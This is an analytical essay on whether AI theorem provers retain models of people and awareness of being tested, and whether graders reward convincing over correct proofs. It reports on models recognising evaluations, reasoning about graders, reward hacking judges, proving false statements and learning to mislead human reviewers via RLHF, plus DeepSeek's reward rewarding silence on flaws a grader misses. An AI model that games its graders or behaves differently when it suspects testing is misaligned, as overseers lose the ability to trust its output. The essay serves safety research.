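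The source of the 100 examples is especially worrying for anyone who hopes that specialization has made a prover safe. The aim was to build a better prover, not to restore a general skill, and the search tool did raise the share of problems it solved on one Lean benchmark from 21.5 to 25.8 percent. Other developers have the same incentive. *LAMP* (2026), which pairs a general model with Lean tools, notes that Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 do not yet offer built-in tool calling and suggests adapting a specialized prover to use tools under a general-purpose planner.

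### Models of people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a coat pocket. A person who keeps track of Anna's belief expects her to look in the drawer. In harder versions, the person has to work out what Ben thinks Anna believes.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that language models do much better on theory of mind tasks than they did two years earlier. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning with checkable answers were more robust than their base models. The paper hypothesizes that this training makes an existing ability more reliable instead of adding new ways of reasoning. If so, the base models already had the ability.

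Other researchers found less benefit from reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse on theory-of-mind questions with more reasoning effort. DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen3 reasoning model did much better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, apparently because the models had been matching options instead of working through the story. Training on such questions doesn't necessarily help either. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a small model could master its training tasks without learning to handle different ones.

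These results suggest that training on mathematics or logic adds little to a model's understanding of people, but they show no sign that it removes that understanding. Skills in the two areas may overlap. *MARO* (2026) trained models through social interaction in groups of AI agents, and their scores in mathematics and instruction-following typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The gain is small and could come from general practice at planning. But if the same parts of a network help with both, a developer could not expect mathematical training to remove everything the model knows about people.

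Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with systems that undermine audits. Such a system has to predict which flaws a particular reviewer will miss. That is harder than guessing where Anna will look for her keys, and these tests do not measure it. A prover that failed all of them might still have learned from mathematical writing which steps readers tend to skip.

### Knowledge of being an AI and of being tested

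The Situational Awareness Dataset is a set of questions about a model's own nature and circumstances. One part, described in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), tests whether a model can recognise that it is being evaluated, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grows with model size as a power law in open-weights models, so a prover built on a large base model probably starts with more of it than one built on a small model.

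Qwen3-32B, the base of the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, is among the models that researchers have examined internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates tests from real use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research, with one member of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Writing a(x) for the activity in one layer at the last token of prompt x, they computed

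v = average of a(real user) − a(evaluator)

score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

A high score means that the activity looks more like that for a real conversation. The researchers then applied this probe to prompts that did not say whether they were tests, some from ordinary chats and some from a test of honesty. In all six models, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7, which means that, given a random chat prompt and a random test prompt, the probe would score the chat prompt higher more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is well short of reliable and describes only the best layer in each model.

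The models rarely express evaluation awareness in their answers. Another language model classified 94.7 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers as containing no sign of it, and most of the rest as containing only weak or ambiguous signs. The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 across all six models. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity toward the evaluation side, most of the models they tried this on mentioned tests more often.

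They also traced this knowledge through the training of Olmo, a family of models whose developers publish versions from each stage. The base models already distinguished tests from real use to some extent. Supervised fine-tuning made the distinction much clearer, and the later stages hardly changed the direction that the probe found. A prover trained from a raw base model may therefore start with a weaker version of this knowledge than one trained from a model that has already had assistant training.

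The evidence is stronger for the large commercial assistants, which some proving systems use without changing their parameters. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that Anthropic's model showed awareness of being tested about 13 percent of the time in one set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by Apollo Research, Astra's reasoning expressed such awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. Astra's rate was 50.6 percent at the maximum setting and 9.6 percent in a simulation of ordinary programming work. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that the newest Claude models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude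 model.

These rates come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that the knowledge is easy to elicit from an unmodified assistant. Numina-Lean-Agent runs on Claude, so it has whatever self-knowledge Claude has.

### Does mathematical work draw on it?

A model that can recognise a test may still ignore that it is being tested while solving a problem. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports on a stretch of o3's training that rewarded only capability, before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of answers in which o3 said it might be facing an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on actual alignment tests and stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks.

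The zero covers only one kind of remark. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted "metagaming", which they define as any reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run on a piece of code. Metagaming increased on the engineering tasks too. It also increased where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so it was not just a side effect of writing more. In one scenario, talk of evaluation became more common over training when researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, but not when they said a low score would. o3's use of self-knowledge apparently depended on whether that knowledge was relevant to what happened next.

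Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during reinforcement learning, an automated rater looked for reasoning about a grader in cases where the prompt had not mentioned one. Such reasoning appeared in most of the long programming tasks at the start of this training and stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the model learned it in earlier training. The flagged transcript that Anthropic chose at random as an example is from a mathematics problem, and in it the model referred to a "grader" twice.

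A single transcript can't show how often this happens in mathematics, and Anthropic believes that in most flagged cases the model doesn't exploit the grader. But the example shows that a general model can think about things other than mathematics while working on a mathematics problem.

Dedicated provers could be different. Many of them reason in English, so outsiders could search their reasoning for similar remarks. For example, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover that begins each problem by reasoning in natural language and can call tools up to 28 times while it works. Counting references to graders, examiners or tests in such reasoning would take little work, and a high count would be informative.

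A low count would be harder to interpret, because what a model writes reveals only some of the knowledge it uses. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Neither side mentioned grading, but a tool that translates internal activity into words described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could do considerably more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning.

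### The test that nobody has published

No one appears to have published a direct test of what a dedicated prover knows about people or about itself. Chung and colleagues' study comes closest, but it concerns tool calling. Goedel-Prover-V2 would be a good model to test because anyone can download both it and its base model, Qwen3-32B, and Heidari and colleagues have already built a probe for Qwen3-32B. Researchers could ask both models the same non-mathematical questions, apply the same probes to both, and check whether any knowledge they find affects proving.

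| Form of knowledge | What researchers would do | Evidence that the prover lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitable | Ask both models the same questions about people and about themselves | Qwen3-32B answers well and the prover only at the level of chance |
| Latent | Probe both models, then briefly retrain the prover on unrelated questions and ask again | The probes find nothing, and the answers do not improve |
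| Used | Suppress the relevant internal activity during proofs, and vary the description of where a problem came from | The prover solves the same share of problems every time |

A prover that has learned to answer everything in Lean would fail a written quiz even if it had kept the relevant knowledge. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to a right and a wrong answer. The brief retraining would have to leave out questions about people, or it might teach the knowledge it was meant to uncover. The retraining would also need a control, such as a model of similar ability trained only on mathematics, but no such model of this size seems to exist.

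The test questions need to be chosen carefully, because Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that models can answer many theory-of-mind questions by shortcuts, without tracking anyone's state of mind. Questions about beliefs are especially prone to this, and questions about intentions are better. For STEM AI, the most useful addition would be to show the prover and its base model flawed proofs and ask which flaws a human reviewer would probably miss.

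Evaluation awareness is harder to probe for in a prover, because nearly everything a prover receives resembles an exam question. Heidari and colleagues' examples of evaluation prompts include school mathematics problems, so a probe that separated chats from tests might only be detecting mathematics. A fair comparison would use mathematics problems for both categories, with the test problems taken from benchmarks and the others from people's research.

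### Does dormant knowledge matter?

On a strict reading, Hubinger's proposal aims to keep a model from ever learning to model people, so a prover with latent models of people already defeats its purpose. On a more lenient reading, this knowledge adds little risk if the prover never uses it in proofs and training never rewards it. Hubinger's wording gives some support to both readings. He wants training "purely" on technical problems, which fits the strict one, but he asks the transparency tools to check what the model thinks about, which is closer to checking what knowledge it uses than what it stores.

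Chung and colleagues' result is the best evidence for the strict reading. If a hundred mathematical examples can restore a general skill, then the model lacked that skill only in one version, and any later update could bring it back. Knowledge of people may well be harder to remove than tool calling, since it comes from all of a base model's training data and not from one late stage. It may also be harder to restore by accident, because searching Mathlib is a form of tool use, but nothing comparable in Lean training requires predicting a reviewer. No experiment has tested either possibility.

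The lenient reading rests on two factual claims, and the one about rewards is better supported. When the reward depends only on whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, a prover gains nothing by guessing what a reviewer would like, unlike in the settings where o3 and Mythos 5.1 speculated about graders. But the claim does not apply to every formal system. Harmonic uses a judge of faithfulness to filter some of Aristotle's training proofs, and Axiom taught its agents a human sense of taste.

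Proving probably does sometimes use knowledge of people, since a prover can exploit the habits of those who set contest problems. Such use is harmless. The lenient reading needs only the narrower claim that a prover doesn't use knowledge about its reviewers or its training, and the missing test would help most in checking that claim.

Evidence from general assistants on this narrower claim is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic said that tests and real use could largely be told apart from Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Transformer reports that suppressing the internal activity associated with artificial scenarios in Sonnet 4.5 sometimes led to more misaligned behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 had evidently been using the knowledge, though even with that activity suppressed it behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

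The lenient reading also has a problem that more reward data cannot fix. A deceptively aligned prover would prove theorems during training as well as an honest one, so Lean would give both the same reward. This training doesn't encourage deception, but it also doesn't penalise the knowledge that makes deception possible. The remaining risk looks low for a small prover with frozen parameters that outputs only Lean, mostly because it has few opportunities to use that knowledge. The risk is considerably higher once developers add tools, continue training or let the model explain its work to people.

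Systems that run an unchanged assistant, such as Numina-Lean-Agent and AlphaProof Nexus, are rated "not met" on the condition about models of people. Goedel-Prover-V2 and the other dedicated provers with general base models are rated "not disclosed", because nobody has measured what they retained. Given the evidence on forgetting, they would probably fail too, at least if latent knowledge counts.

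## When people grade written proofs, does training reward correct proofs or convincing ones?

Training rewards whichever written proofs the grader accepts, and some of those may be wrong. A prover that writes prose might therefore gain by guessing what a reviewer would like, unlike a prover that only Lean checks. Writing a correct proof is the easiest way to a high score if the grader is hard to fool, but reinforcement learning can find a weakness in the grader without anyone intending it.

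### From an expert's mark to a training score

Reinforcement learning produces far more proofs than people can read, so developers use a model to grade them. Mathematicians first mark a sample of proofs using a rubric that sets out what earns or loses points, and developers train the grader to predict those marks. The grader then scores new proofs, and training adjusts the prover toward the ones that score well.

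Human judgement can enter this process at three points, and a developer may use it at all of them.

| Use of human judgement | What training fits to it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| People grade the finished system at a contest | Nothing | The marks can still serve as an independent check |
| People's marks train the grader | The grader | The grader learns what experts notice and what they miss |
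| The grader's score trains the prover | The prover | The prover gains from anything the grader accepts |

Grading at a contest doesn't affect the system's training, which is over by then. The other two uses optimize the system against human judgement. They can also make a later contest result weaker evidence that the proofs are correct, even if the contest's officials had no part in the training. Experts who mark olympiad proofs have similar backgrounds and habits, so the officials may miss the same flaws as the experts who trained the grader.

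OpenAI and Google said little about how they scored written proofs during training, although the 50 experts whom Google thanked may have supplied marks for a grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) take Google's result to show that language models can verify complex proofs, but this is a competitor's inference.

Companies also use other language models to check a model's work when it answers, according to Scientific American. This favours proofs that the checkers rate highly, though much more weakly than training does.

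### DeepSeek's grader, and the prover that starts as a copy of it

DeepSeek published its whole method for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in prose and grades them. The company started from a general base model and collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

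DeepSeek then trained the grader, which it calls a verifier, by reinforcement learning. The grader lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score s′. If the expert's mark is s, the grader's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its answer has the required format. A score of 0.5 for a proof that the expert marked 0 therefore earns half the reward.

Shao and colleagues noticed that a grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing problems that don't exist. They had experts mark the grader's criticisms as well, and trained a second model on those marks to judge whether the alleged problems exist and justify the score. This judgment became another factor in the grader's reward. On proofs set aside for testing, the second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. However,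 the grader had been trained to get high ratings from this same model.

In each round, DeepSeek trains the grader first and then initializes the prover with the grader's parameters, so the prover starts with what the grader has learned about how experts mark proofs. The prover's prompt includes the marking rules and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Shao and colleagues say they want the model to be aware of its reward function and to maximize the reward by deliberate reasoning.

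DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore fails the condition about models of people because of its proof training as well as its general base model. Its developers taught it to predict reviewers and then rewarded it for satisfying a model that imitates them, which is almost exactly what Kumar and Garrabrant thought would spoil an audit. A network that had learned only from mathematics would acquire the same knowledge from this training. The knowledge covers only how experts mark proofs, not what people want in general, but it is the part that matters most for checking the prover's work. The prompt also includes the information that the model is under evaluation, which gives it some self-knowledge.

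The prover must review its own proof as well as write it. DeepSeek added this step because the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The reward is

0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-review)

where s′ is now the prover's score for its own proof and s is the grader's. The following table assumes that the self-review gets full marks for quality.

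| The proof | Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the prover calls it correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the prover admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, but the prover calls it correct | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Flawed in a way the grader misses, and the prover calls it correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed in a way the grader misses, but the prover admits it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

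The formula rewards agreement with the grader, which is the same as rewarding honesty only to the extent that the grader is right. A prover that has noticed a flaw in its proof gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw if the grader also finds it, but for staying silent if the grader misses it.

DeepSeek addresses this by continuing to improve the grader on the prover's latest proofs. At first, people labelled these proofs with help from the grader's reviews. This became too slow as the problems got harder and the errors subtler, so DeepSeek automated it. The grader writes many independent reviews of a proof, and repeated checks decide by majority whether each criticism is genuine. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no review finds a genuine problem, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In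 the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all the human ones. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

The contest results are good evidence that the prover learned mathematics and not just persuasion. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed every review. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof. They judged that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews. On the others, the prover usually pointed out the real gaps itself. But these contests include only a couple of dozen problems in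 total, and the main results don't report how often the finished grader passes a flawed proof, which is the number that matters most here.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 60 percent of a prover's proofs are correct, and that the grader passes 95 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the flawed ones. Then the share of passed proofs that are correct is

0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 93 percent

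Now suppose that training makes the flawed proofs more convincing, so that 60 percent of them pass, but makes no more of the proofs correct. The share falls to

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.57 / 0.81 ≈ 70 percent

Meanwhile, the overall pass rate has risen from 61 to 81 percent, so a developer who looked only at the training score would think the prover had improved a lot.

Training usually makes more proofs correct too, which can hide how much less reliable the grading has become. If the share of correct proofs rises from 60 to 90 percent, about 93 percent of the proofs that pass are again correct, even though the grader now accepts most of the flawed ones. The problem reappears when someone gives the same prover harder problems.

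| Share of proofs that are correct | Value of a pass if 10% of flawed proofs pass | Value of a pass if 60% of flawed proofs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 60% | 93% | 70% |
| 10% | 51% | 15% |

For the best current models, olympiad problems are like the top row, and open research problems are probably more like the bottom row. A good contest record is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a passing grade on an unsolved problem.

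### How closely model graders agree with people

A pass rate of 60 percent for flawed proofs is plausible. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs that five AI models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7 percent of them, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent. Even if Llama passed every proof the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70 percent of the ones they failed. Other graders were less lenient, but Claude Opus 4.5 still inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the models that wrote the proofs had trained against these graders, so the graders were lenient even without any optimization against them.

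The best graders have since done much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the MathArena tests, compares the scores three model graders gave on the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the scores after human review.

| Proofs written by | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
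| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 almost exactly matched the reviewed scores. The other two graders were accurate on the strong proofs but too generous with the weak ones, so they would have looked reliable if their results had been averaged over good proofs alone. The reviewers were correcting grades that models had already given, which may have biased the human scores toward the models' grades.

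Deliberately planted errors are harder to catch. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the previous year's USA olympiad, with each error designed to lower the score by a particular number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

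Agreement among the experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the official marking scheme, and none got above 0.53 without them. Most of the graders that Ospanov and colleagues examined in detail were too lenient, and one, Kimi K2.5, gave about two points too many on average. The choice of graders and marking schemes may explain part of the contrast with GPT-5.4's performance. But training rewards a prover for finding errors that its grader overlooks, so planted errors may be a better guide to what happens late in training than the mistakes that models happen to make.

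Combining several graders helps. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded the same answers by Claude Opus 4.5 to 35 problems. The scores they gave ranged from 31 to 72 percent but averaged 46.0, close to the human expert's 46.8. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap graders agree with people on pass or fail as well as the most advanced models do, at 1 to 10 percent of the cost. Requiring unanimous verdicts made a pass more trustworthy, while majority voting rejected fewer correct proofs. Unanimity seems safer for training, because passing a flawed proof reinforces its errors, while failing a correct one mostly wastes computation.

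### Proofs of statements that are false

Asking models to prove something false is another way to test whether they prefer a convincing argument to a correct one. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and used GPT-5-mini to turn them into plausible but false statements, which an olympiad medalist then refined or discarded. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the difference is 40, which is false.

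A model failed if it offered a proof of the false statement. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, failed on 29 percent of the 504 statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on 70 percent. A model judge sorted the responses and agreed with human labels on 95 percent of a sample of 250.

The models failed more often on problems they found hard. On statements made from proof problems, GPT-5 failed 21.5 percent of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 percent of the time when it couldn't. One would expect this pattern if a model supplies a convincing argument when it can't find a correct one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was an exception, failing about equally often whether or not it could solve the original.

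*Beyond Benchmarks* describes a successor, BrokenArXiv, which uses 87 false statements made from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model succeeds if it recognizes the statement as false or admits that it cannot prove it, so higher scores are better. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 72 percent, GPT-5.4 38 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5 percent. GPT-5.4 had written nearly perfect proofs for the USA olympiad, yet it claimed to prove most of these false statements. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 34 points higher, which shows that the weakness can shrink quickly.

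Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which suggests that the model is trying to please the user, but it may have learned to assume that every problem has a solution. Almost every problem in its training does, so a model that always makes this assumption loses very little reward. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) make a similar argument in *Euston*, and they tried to correct the habit in a small open model by training it on 3,026 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. The reward depended only on whether the model's verdict was correct, and no model graded the answers.

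Before this training, the model rejected true and false statements about equally often. Afterwards it rejected 79 percent of the false ones but also 51.5 percent of the true ones. BrokenArXiv contains only false statements, so it cannot measure how often a model rejects true ones. Cheng and colleagues used a version that asks models to judge the statements, and their model's score rose from 40 to 87 percent, but a model that answered "false" every time would have scored 100. BrokenMath partly avoids this problem because Petrov and colleagues also tested the models on the original problems, where GPT-5 again did best.

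These tests measure how often a model argues for something false, but they don't show that a grader taught it to do so. Showing that requires an experiment comparing a model before and after training.

### Experiments that trained models to convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, though it doesn't concern mathematics. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers using models that imitate human judgement, and programs using a couple of simple tests, because they had found that people checked code this way. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

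Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply in all three setups.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

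The models had learned to invent more believable evidence for wrong answers, and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and became more accurate. The researchers gave people little time and used models that are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to expert graders and current provers. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training, with no intention to deceive, can make a human grader's pass less trustworthy. These increases would lower the value of a pass by 8 or 9 percentage points if the other numbers in the worked example stayed the same, compared with 23 in the example.

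In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied the problem in school mathematics. They trained a small grader to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and a much larger prover with two roles. In its helpful role, the prover was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the grader, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did so. The next round's grader learned from both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

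To measure how robust the graders had become, Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers that were rewarded only for convincing them, whether or not the solutions were correct. Against a grader with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, this training could push the share of correct solutions below 20 percent, and it kept working until the fourth round. Graders with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all such provers after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers tried.

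In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a grader as large as the prover did not become more robust. They suspect that a prover so similar to its grader can simulate the grader's mistakes more easily, although they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. This is a concern for DeepSeek's method, in which the prover starts as a copy of the grader.

The game also made solutions easier for people to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution found its work increasingly hard to judge. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable but were less accurate. Some pressure to be convincing is therefore useful, as long as another part of the reward depends on correctness. In this game, that part relied on a stored answer, which problems that ask for a proof usually lack.

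More recent experiments suggest that better graders reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader, and compared the grader's verdicts with those of a panel of reference models. The strong grader's scores stayed close to the panel's throughout, but the panel still rejected 15 to 28 percent of the points that this grader newly awarded as training went on.

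The loopholes can also be crude. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, which overwhelmed the model judge and produced false passes. Once the developers noticed this, they fixed it by adding a style check. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) offers a way to screen a judge before training by predicting which of its flaws a model would learn to exploit.

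### Does it help that mathematical errors are objective?

Whether a step in a proof follows from earlier steps doesn't depend on what the reader thinks. On this view, the results from question answering are weak evidence about mathematics, because a good enough grader will find every error, and then only correct proofs will convince them.

For competition problems, training has largely rewarded correct proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the best model released before the 2025 USA olympiad scored just below 5 percent on it, and a year later GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent after human review. A model that had only learned to sound right would not have improved that much when graded by reviewers with a marking scheme. In early 2025, Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* described the opposite trend. Each new model's proofs took him longer to see through, often because they assumed what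 they were meant to prove, and he worried that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming truthful. The olympiad results count against this as a general prediction. In his replies to a critic, Demski claims more narrowly that models improve where good feedback is available and remain unreliable where it isn't, and this claim has held up better.

Feedback on written proofs is less objective than the errors themselves, partly because every prose proof leaves something out and a grader must decide whether the omission is acceptable. DeepSeek's grading scale includes a middle mark of 0.5 partly for such cases. Experts don't fully agree on these decisions. The two who marked Ospanov and colleagues' proofs gave the same score only 58 percent of the time, though they were within a point of each other 85 percent of the time. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, human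 experts agreed with each other only moderately, about as much as they agreed with a model. A grader that learns which omissions experts accept is learning their conventions, and a prover trained against that grader learns which steps it can leave out without losing marks.

Competitions also supply reference solutions and marking schemes, which new research does not have. Ospanov and colleagues note that their best grading method requires them.

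Finally, repeated review helps only with flaws that the grader sometimes catches. If a single review misses a certain flaw nine times out of ten, the chance that 64 independent reviews all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 percent. But suppose that 5 percent of flawed proofs contain a mistake that no copy of the grader recognizes. Those proofs pass all 64 reviews, and an automatic labelling system like DeepSeek's would record them as correct and train the next grader on them. Reinforcement learning makes such proofs more common, because they always earn full reward, while the prover's other flawed proofs are caught and do not.

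The objectivity of mathematics helps here only if some check can catch errors the grader misses. Human experts can do this if their marks haven't shaped the reward, but they are slow, and DeepSeek stopped using them to label proofs when the errors became too subtle to mark efficiently. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, concludes that verification must come from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", and gives the kernel of a proof assistant as the example.

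## How much of the independent check does a proof assistant restore?

A grader trained on people's marks can share their blind spots, whereas Lean's kernel isn't trained at all. The kernel still isn't strictly an independent audit, because developers train provers such as AlphaProof to satisfy it. It remains trustworthy under that training because, bugs aside, it accepts only valid proofs.

Lean restores nearly all of what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted from an independent check of a proof's validity. It does much less to show that the theorem is the one people wanted, and it gives no information about what the prover knows.

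### What a pass guarantees

According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, if Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. Anyone relying on the result still has to check whether the formal statement matches the prose, whether the definitions are the intended ones, and which axioms the proof assumes.

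The axioms are the easiest to check. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and any file can add one. For example, Lean accepts this file:

```
axiom oops : False
theorem t : 2 + 2 = 5 := oops.elim
```

The first line assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows. The command `#print axioms t` reveals this assumption by listing `oops`. For an ordinary proof it lists at most three standard axioms. It also reveals any `sorry` in an earlier lemma that the theorem depends on, which the tick marks beside the theorem in Lean's editor do not.

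No such command can reveal that a statement or a definition differs from what people meant. Someone has to read them.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose someone claims in prose that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative number. The claim is false, since 2 − 3 = −1. But a careless translation of it is easy to prove:

```
theorem t (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := Nat.zero_le (a - b)
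```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction on ℕ has to return a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the result would be negative, as in 2 − 3. The theorem is true for this operation, and the kernel accepts it. A faithful translation would treat a and b as integers before subtracting, and then no proof would exist.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example. A prose argument defines n as the smallest natural number with a certain property, then uses 1/(n + 1) in some routine algebra. No number has the property, so the argument is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0 without any warning and Lean accepts the algebra.

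They also prove that no program can decide, for every definition in a certain infinite family, whether the number it describes exists. They conclude that faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem. This result concerns the worst case. For a single theorem, a competent reader can usually tell whether the translation is faithful.

Mistranslations also appear in material that specialists use. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a version of the miniF2F benchmark with corrections to its formal statements. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a public collection of open problems in Lean whose maintainers invite users to fix "misformalisations".

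A more serious case came in spring 2026, when Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and could not find a single statement without a fatal error among the 56 percent of target statements that Meta had counted as formalized. Lean had accepted the code. Meta had also checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models, which missed the errors that this expert soon noticed.

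Errors like these matter more for hard problems, because a prover that cannot prove the real theorem may still prove a mistranslated one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of formal statements are mistranslated and the prover can prove half of those. If it can also prove 90 percent of the faithful statements, about 3 percent of its accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem. If it can prove only 10 percent of the faithful statements, that share rises to about 21 percent. People therefore have good reason to review the formal statements a prover has proved, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaProof Nexus.

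### Checking against a trusted statement

Lean's comparator tool addresses the risk that a prover changes the statement. Someone the user trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover then submits a solution file. According to Reservoir, if the comparison succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check.

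The comparison includes every definition the statement depends on, so a prover cannot make a theorem easier by redefining subtraction. In the subtraction example, comparator rejects a solution about ℕ if the challenge treats a and b as integers, but accepts it if the person who wrote the challenge mistakenly used ℕ.

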